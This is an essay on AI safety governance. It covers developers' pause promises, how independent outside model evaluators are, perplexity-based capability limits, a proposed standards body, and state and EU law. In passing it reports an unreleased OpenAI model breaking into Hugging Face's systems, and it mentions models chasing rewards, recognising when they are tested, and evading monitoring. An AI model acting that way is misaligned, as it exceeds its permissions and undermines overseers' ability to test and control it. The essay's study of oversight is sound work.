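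This defence depends on the company being more careful than whoever would overtake it, and every developer can believe that about itself. Mowshowitz objects that saying cooperation is impossible makes it less likely, because rivals that might have held back now expect Anthropic to continue. Williams and Freund agree that the collective-action problem is real and largely accept Anthropic's reasons for the change. But they argue that a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should push harder for regulation than Anthropic was at the time. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments but not the risk reports and public goals.

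The argument is much weaker against a delay of weeks than against a pause of years. A developer with a lead of several months can use some of that time to work on safeguards without falling behind. How long it can delay depends on the size of its lead, which the company may not know and has a reason to understate.

### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI's 2025 framework contained a similar promise. If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development of that model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. A commentary from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI hadn't yet specified how it would respond to Critical models.

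On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It let internal work continue if it met stricter security controls, instead of halting all development. Another reason for concern was that a different unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, on 18 August. OpenAI released Astra 16 days later.

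OpenAI can reasonably say that it kept the spirit of the promise, since it strengthened its safeguards before resuming its largest training run. But it worked out what a Critical model required while the model was waiting for release. Outsiders had no earlier standard for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether those requirements were lenient. Critics can cite the old wording when a developer loosens a published limit, but not when the limit never specified a response.

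OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra and stopped some frontier training for two weeks. It later said that the pause had hurt it competitively, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In November, it gave Astra as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. These are the company's own accounts, but the delays are evidence against the view that developers never make sacrifices for safety.

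In April 2026 Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. The training delay Anthropic announced in November is the first that could plausibly qualify. But it doesn't qualify if the forecasters are right that it will delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

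## What makes an outside evaluator independent

Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI set and changed their limits without needing any outsider's approval. An outside evaluator could supply some of the missing scrutiny. This is an organisation other than the developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, partly accepts this role for outsiders. It wrote in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that they can, "where appropriate", confirm safety claims, bring independent methods and add expertise.

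But an evaluator that a developer picks, pays and can drop has its own reasons to please the developer. Outsiders can judge how strong those reasons are, and how much the evaluator could have found, by asking six questions:

1. Who chooses the evaluator?
2. Who pays it?
3. What may it see?
4. How long does it have?
5. What may it publish?
6. Does it depend on being invited back?

An evaluator's willingness to report problems depends partly on who chooses it, who pays it and whether it hopes to be hired again. Its access to the model and the time it has affect whether it can find problems, and its publication rights affect whether anyone besides the developer learns of them.

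### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, factories there that could pollute heavily had needed a yearly audit. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

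Under the system's rules, auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

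The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new system, which ran for the 2009 and 2010 audits. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these factories made unannounced visits and repeated 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
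- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some factories under the old system. There, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put a factory within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just under the limit, perhaps because a spotless result would have looked suspicious. Under the new system, the rate of false reports was 23 percentage points lower, at about 6%. The old system's readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations lower than the colleges', and the new system closed between 50% and 70% of that gap.

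Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

Audit firms reported more truthfully under the new system, when the factory had not hired them and someone might check their work. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems. The new system therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

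The experiment shows that the package of changes produced these results, but not how much each change contributed. Every factory in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat checks, and accuracy pay began for all of them in the same year. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that accuracy pay helped in its own right. They also argue that the changes depend on one another, because a factory could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat checks, and a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor customers if assignment were not random. Their reasoning about incentives is sound, but the experiment did not test it.

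Qualifications, certificates and the three-year limit were not enough, since all were in force under the old system and more than a quarter of the readings were still false.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | AI evaluators in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The factory | A random draw | Usually the developer |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool | Donors, the developer or both |
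| What it may see | The factory and its waste | The same | What the developer allows |
| How long it has | About three days a year | The same | Four business days to 11 weeks |
| Who gets the findings | The factory and the regulator | The same | The developer, then the public after redactions |
| Needs to be invited back | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who checks its work | Hardly anyone | Colleges repeat 20% of measurements | Nobody regularly |

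AI developers have recently given outside evaluators better access but have mostly kept the power to choose them. The Gujarat experiment left access unchanged and took the choice of evaluator away from the factories.

The comparison has limits. Two teams that sample the same pipe should get nearly the same number, but competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model gives a novice "significant" help. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, while few organisations can test AI for any particular danger. There is also no evidence that AI evaluators invent results. They are more likely to be tempted to soften a conclusion or postpone an awkward question.

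### Who chooses and who pays

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests and on assessors the companies choose. This account omits government testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute, but it is accurate for most private evaluation before a model's release.

METR charges developers no fees. However, it gets computing power that it doesn't fully pay for and access to unreleased models, and it has disclosed that this gives it a reason to keep relations with the companies "cordial", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and uses the computing power they provide for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company could therefore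 hurt METR by withdrawing this support, even if it had never paid METR.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others. It says in each public report whether the company paid, and it refuses any funding that depends on the results. This arrangement resembles Gujarat's flat fee, except that the company being tested pays the evaluator and can choose a different one next time.

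Accenture, a consulting firm, has a more direct conflict. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture's evaluators would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to use Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found no mention of the possible conflict in either company's press release. Accenture is large enough to afford losing the evaluation work, which a small nonprofit might not be, but a harsh report could damage a product it helps promote. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was in a similar position in the early 2000s. It overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

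Days after the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. They called for embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer, to have no other significant commercial business with that developer. Accenture would fail that condition unless its other work for Anthropic is minor.

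### Access and time

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but then got only four days. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard written by the AI Evaluator Forum. The Forum notes in the standard that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio (2026) had access to an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, for six weekdays, from 2 to 9 April.

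Four days leaves little time for anything beyond automated tests, and an evaluator that discovers weak elicitation on the third day can't do much about it. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release and that he expects this to get worse. Readers can tell from SecureBio's disclosure that they should treat a reassuring result from those four days as weak evidence.

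Embedded evaluators can start earlier and see more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, so the company still has a say in which questions they investigate.

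Outside evaluators need to talk to a developer's staff as well as read its files. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor mainly needs to talk to people, and that one with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. Staff will talk less freely if they fear punishment. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but one of the two wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties, which would make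 evaluators' work harder whatever the reason for the dismissals.

Closer access also puts independence at risk, because evaluators who work alongside and socialise with a developer's staff may find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called Anthropic's plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Evaluators could reduce this risk by rotating their embedded staff, or by having colleagues who never work at the developer approve the conclusions. But without closer access, evaluators have to judge from outside with four days and whatever the developer sends, and METR's 11-week study suggests that closer access is worth some risk of capture.

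### The right to publish

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that the company may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The harder cases are unfavourable findings that are also confidential, and outsiders can't check whether Anthropic cut any from METR's November report. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

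Some details are dangerous to publish, so Chiodo goes too far in saying that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Evaluators can instead limit the developer's control over redactions and tell readers how the redactions affect the report. SecureBio lets a developer point out confidential business information but gives it no authority to hide poor results, and states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants a time limit on the redaction process. Without one, a company could delay a report until the model has been on sale for months or a newer one has come out.

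Anthropic has written stronger terms for a different group, the outside reviewers of its risk reports. They receive the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They also say publicly whether they agree with the reasons for redacting the public version, and whether the redacted passages matter to any disagreement they have with the company. They can criticise Anthropic's behaviour during the review. Readers still can't see the redacted evidence, but someone who has seen it tells them whether leaving it out is misleading.

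### Being invited back

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators, because no law requires companies to let them in. Even an unpaid evaluator can feel this pressure if it wants to be invited back. If a harsh report cut its chance of being invited to assess each of a company's next five models from 90% to 60%, it would assess an average of 3 of them instead of 4.5. Staff who believe their work helps prevent disasters would then have an unselfish reason to soften the report, and may find doing so easier to justify than taking a bribe.

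METR's recent history is some evidence against the worry that developers will stop inviting evaluators who criticize them. In May 2026 METR published a review that found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, and by October Anthropic had given METR's staff more access than before. But Anthropic was under heavy public pressure by then, and METR is the best-known evaluator in the field. A less prominent group could lose its invitation without anyone noticing.

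A developer could remove much of this pressure by appointing an evaluator for several years, under a contract that forbids dismissal over the findings. The AI Evaluator Forum similarly calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

### Jobs, personal ties and a shared outlook

Under AEF-1, evaluators state whether anyone working on an assessment is also employed by the developer or a direct competitor. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that this misses people who have just left a developer or are about to join one. Citing METR's disclosures, it reports that an evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR still correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous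 48 months.

AEF-1 also doesn't expressly prohibit a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator, though the evaluator must disclose any shares the competitor owns. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If the stake did influence Goodfire, Goodfire would more likely be too hard on OpenAI than too soft.

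Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its risk reports are stricter about money and family. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and none of these people may have a relative, romantic partner or housemate who works there. Reviewers should also not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic describes the rules on conflicts as a minimum, but they don't mention recent jobs or job offers, which may be the most common conflict in a field where people often move between developers and evaluators.

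Some critics object to evaluators' beliefs as well as their connections. Many evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members as largely part of one network, with shared funders and people who move between its organisations and the AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives also consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is married to a man who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended, and that it takes no funding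 from the leading developers.

These complaints imply different errors, which will not neatly cancel out. An evaluator with friends at a company might be lenient, while one who fears catastrophe might see danger in weak evidence. A shared outlook also affects which dangers evaluators look for. If they worry about the same few catastrophes as Anthropic's safety staff, they may confirm the company's list of thresholds without asking what is missing.

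Adding evaluators from the same network helps less than it seems to. Suppose five evaluators estimate a model's danger, and half the variance in their errors comes from shared assumptions. The average of their estimates is then about as accurate as the average of 1.7 independent ones.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well suited to evaluating its models. That is a good reason not to ban everyone with ties to a developer, but it doesn't make the ties harmless. On the panels that write American heart specialists' treatment guidelines, a member with a relevant tie to a company can join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations the tie affects. An evaluator could likewise let a recent Anthropic employee help design the tests but not approve the verdict. In its letter,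 the AI Evaluator Forum also calls on developers to bring in several organisations with differing viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements.

### Comparing the remedies

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that an independent nonprofit, rather than developers, select and pay the assessors. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by the paper's estimate. The nonprofit would run the fund and rotate the assessors after a set period.

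This proposal is the closest to Gujarat's central pool and assigned auditors. Rotation alone would probably achieve little, because Gujarat's old system already had it. The plan's main weakness is that a company could stop contributing if it disliked the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own body, to help set up the fund. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would both accredit evaluators and decide who got paid.

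Even without a shared fund, a developer could pay for its own evaluation while an outside body picked the evaluator from a qualified list, which would stop the developer from choosing a lenient one. For biology or hacking, the list might contain only two or three names, so the choice would be far from random. But an evaluator would still gain little from pleasing a company that couldn't choose it again.

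Brundage and colleagues focus on access, proposing four levels of audit graded by how much an auditor can verify without taking the company's word. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine the whole company instead of a single model. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Readers could use the grades to judge how much confidence a clean report deserves. Grades alone would not stop a company from picking a friendly auditor, so the proposal also includes standard contract terms, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body that could strip bad auditors of their accreditation. Many of the authors work for organisations that might carry out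 such audits, so they have experience of the problem but also an interest in the plan.

A right to publish would be the quickest remedy to adopt, because a developer can grant it in a contract without waiting for a new institution. But it does the least to change what an evaluator wants to say. Under the old system, Gujarat's auditors sent their reports straight to the regulator, yet many were false.

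AI evaluation also lacks an equivalent of the colleges' return visits. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the first one's tests. If the first had deliberately skewed ten results, the reruns would have about an 89% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Reruns would also catch honest mistakes, such as poor tools or a misconfigured test. They would be less useful for checking expert judgements, such as whether a model's help to a weapon-maker is "significant". To check those, a second evaluator would have to read the same evidence and publish its own verdict.

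## Limits set jointly by developers or by law

Even a fully independent evaluator may have to judge a model against a limit that the model's developer wrote. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on their limits together. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which developers could relax as they became more confident in their safety methods. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman also wanted shared standards so that careful companies would not fall behind less careful ones.

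A common limit would answer Anthropic's argument that a company that pauses alone just hands the lead to others. If every developer has the same limit, none can gain an advantage by choosing a looser one. But developers would still share an interest in keeping the common limit loose.

### Measuring ability by perplexity

OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Testers show it a passage it hasn't seen and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a passage of *N* tokens:

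perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*), with *n* = *N*

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. The logarithms add up to −4.61, so the average negative logarithm is 1.15 and the perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between about three equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI reports the average negative logarithm (1.15 here), called log-perplexity or loss.

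Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's figures eight days earlier. They come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code kept out of training. The table combines them with the abilities listed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. The middle columns assume natural logarithms, the standard for this measure.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI saw |
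|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

A chatbot and a model that solves open problems in mathematics differ by only about ten percentage points in the third column of figures. Pachocki acknowledged that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. A perplexity limit therefore has the same weakness as a limit based on a biology quiz, since the score doesn't show where the danger begins.

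Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is his guess about where new abilities will appear, not a proposed cap. He wants developers to stay within the limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a replacement for the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. If each company decided for itself whether it had reached that milestone, the conflict of interest would return.

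### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He published the equivalent figures for Claude models and welcomed OpenAI's openness, but argued that perplexity leaves out too much. It measures pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks and can add a great deal of ability without changing the pretraining score.

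Kaplan compared OpenAI's scores with an index that combines many tests of ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the numbers:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Ability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A cap of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining scores, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

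Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure. A company could stop pretraining just short of the cap and put the rest of its effort into reinforcement learning. He warns that this could make models less safe, because badly designed practice tasks can teach a model to chase rewards instead of doing what people want. Anthropic's larger models have scored better on its automated tests for misaligned behaviour, so a cap on pretraining might keep developers from building better-behaved models. Kaplan acknowledges that larger models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes those scores harder to interpret.

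Pachocki had already conceded part of this. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he noted that step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity, and he proposed using other measurements too. So the two companies disagree less about the facts than about how much weight to give perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, but notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. Perplexity's main advantage is that models don't reach the top of the scale, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 nearly did on Anthropic's research tests.

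### How a yardstick can favour one company

A cap on perplexity would constrain a company that relies on better pretraining more than one that relies on reinforcement learning. A cap based on ability tests would favour a company whose models are strongest at things the tests leave out.

A model's loss per token also depends on how it divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 80. One divides the passage into 100 tokens and scores 0.80, and the other divides it into 80 tokens and scores 1.00. A limit that stops models scoring below 0.90 would stop the first model and allow the second. Developers could fix this by measuring the loss per character, but they would also have to agree on which text to use.

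OpenAI probably doesn't benefit from using its own code as the test text. If its models trained on similar code, they would predict the test text better, and under a cap, better predictions would bring the company to the limit sooner. But OpenAI can't share that code with every rival, so a common test would need new text that no developer had seen, and someone to keep it secret.

Kaplan would combine several measures: tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, embedded outside auditors, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Anthropic had already let METR's staff in and adopted a 14-day wait, just as OpenAI was already tracking perplexity. Each company therefore recommended methods it was already using, which is a reason to let someone else choose the measures, or at least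 to require several that favour different companies. The overlap is not evidence of bad faith, since people usually use the methods they believe in.

### A standards body that the developers pay for

An industry standards body could set the limits. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund it, but most of its board would be independent technical experts. It would test the most advanced models for skill at hacking, biology and deception. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing the tests could later become a condition of selling in the United States, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

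OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By the end of that month the body was still only a plan, with the reported name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Hassabis had wanted it running before the end of 2026.

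If the board chose the tests and the testers, developers could not pick lenient ones. A common fund would resemble the central pool that paid Gujarat's pollution auditors. Thirty days is also far longer than the four days SecureBio got with Astra. A private body could pay specialists well and revise its tests faster than Congress revises a law.

It might also be less exposed to politics than a government agency. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, four months after banning the company from the Pentagon. Whatever the reasons for the suspension, a government in a dispute with a company also has interests that could sway its judgement of that company's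 models.

*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) draws the opposite lesson from finance, arguing that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. FINRA has legal backing, since brokers who deal with the public generally have to join and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most of its rules. Even so, FINRA's own 2009 review found that it had missed repeated warnings about a multibillion-dollar fraud by the financier Allen Stanford. An AI self-regulator without such backing would be weaker, because a company that disliked its findings could leave.

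Cohere, a smaller rival developer, objected that the body could act as a cartel. Hassabis would exempt start-ups, but a company of Cohere's size could face rules that its largest competitors had helped to write. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued for a federal agency like the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models, although his company is also helping to create the private body.

An independent board would need the right to demand results from developers and run its own tests, including tests that no developer had a reason to pay for. Independence would not be enough if the companies supplied all the board's evidence. Company data shaped the hygienists' committee's limits even though company scientists had no vote.

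### California, New York and Europe

Three sets of rules already cover safety frameworks, and all three let the developer set its own thresholds.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and test thresholds for catastrophic risk, and they must give reasons for any material change to it within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't specify which model capabilities would make that risk too high.

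New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the developer's own policy allowed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. The act requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours and creates an office to oversee developers.

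The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models can show that they comply with the Act by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025, which requires them to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. A developer defines its own levels of risk, but it must justify them, leave a safety margin and, in most cases, use independent evaluators.

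The developer must also send its framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, which can challenge them. For example, the Code makes developers report to the office on how well people can monitor a model, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

| | Who chooses the dangers | Who sets the thresholds | Who can challenge the developer | Largest fine |
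|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The state, in broad terms | The developer | The attorney general, for breaking the law or the framework | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The state, in broad terms | The developer | State officials, on similar grounds | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU Code | The EU, which names four | The developer, with reasons | The AI Office, including on whether the reasons are adequate | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

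The AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could impose these fines. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

The American laws may not cover many powerful models, because they measure a model's size by the number of computing operations used to train it. In his reply to OpenAI, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. SB 53 counts later training as well as pretraining. If Kaplan's figures also include later training, most of those models fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Europe's threshold is ten times lower and would cover more of them.

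### Does enforcement reward weak promises?

A law that makes companies keep their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer writes in its framework that it won't release a model that succeeds at more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and another writes that it will apply "appropriate safeguards" to dangerous models. If both release models that succeed at 30%, the models are equally dangerous, but California could easily show that the first developer had broken its framework, while the second could defend almost any decision.

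There is some evidence that this happens. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety laws, who criticised the framework as weaker than the policy and said it had no binding provisions on models that only staff use. This is a critic's description, but a company's lawyers would have good reason to recommend a separate document, because it limits what a state can punish.

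The separate legal document also has a benefit. If Anthropic had to defend every sentence of its main policy in court, it would probably make fewer ambitious commitments there. Weak legal wording may therefore be necessary to keep the voluntary policy demanding. However, readers can mistake the stronger voluntary policy for the enforceable document.

Audits don't solve this problem if they check only whether a company followed its own policy. Such an auditor would have to clear xAI for a dishonesty rate of 49%, because xAI had set its limit at 50%. Illinois added audits of this kind in SB 315, which it passed in 2026 with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* calls SB 315 the strictest state law at the time but not a particularly burdensome one.

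Fines of $1 million do little to change a developer's incentives, since that is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company that has SB 53's main duties. Bad publicity or a lawsuit probably worries a developer more. Lawmakers could give developers less reason to be vague by requiring every framework to include specific test results that would trigger action, and by letting a regulator reject limits that are too loose. The EU Code comes closest to this, because a developer has to justify its limits to the AI Office as well as follow them.

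### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

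Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check them too, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. On 3 December the White House announced dates, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

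- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" have its board committee review compliance.

The dates make it easier to see whether a company has met its commitments. But the Accord names no common auditor or standard testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies are to develop standards among themselves. So each company can choose its own auditor, who checks whether the company's controls work as the company intended. The auditors will start work up to a month before the minimum standards are due. NVIDIA's framework had no capability thresholds when METR last counted, so unless it has added some, its auditor will have none to check.

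Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, said in October that voluntary promises would not work because there was "just too much profit motive" and a collective-action problem, as MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports. The Accord could slightly reduce the collective-action problem, because six rivals made the same promises at once, but it does little about the profit motive.

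### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for the most advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | Who writes the limits | Who tests | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
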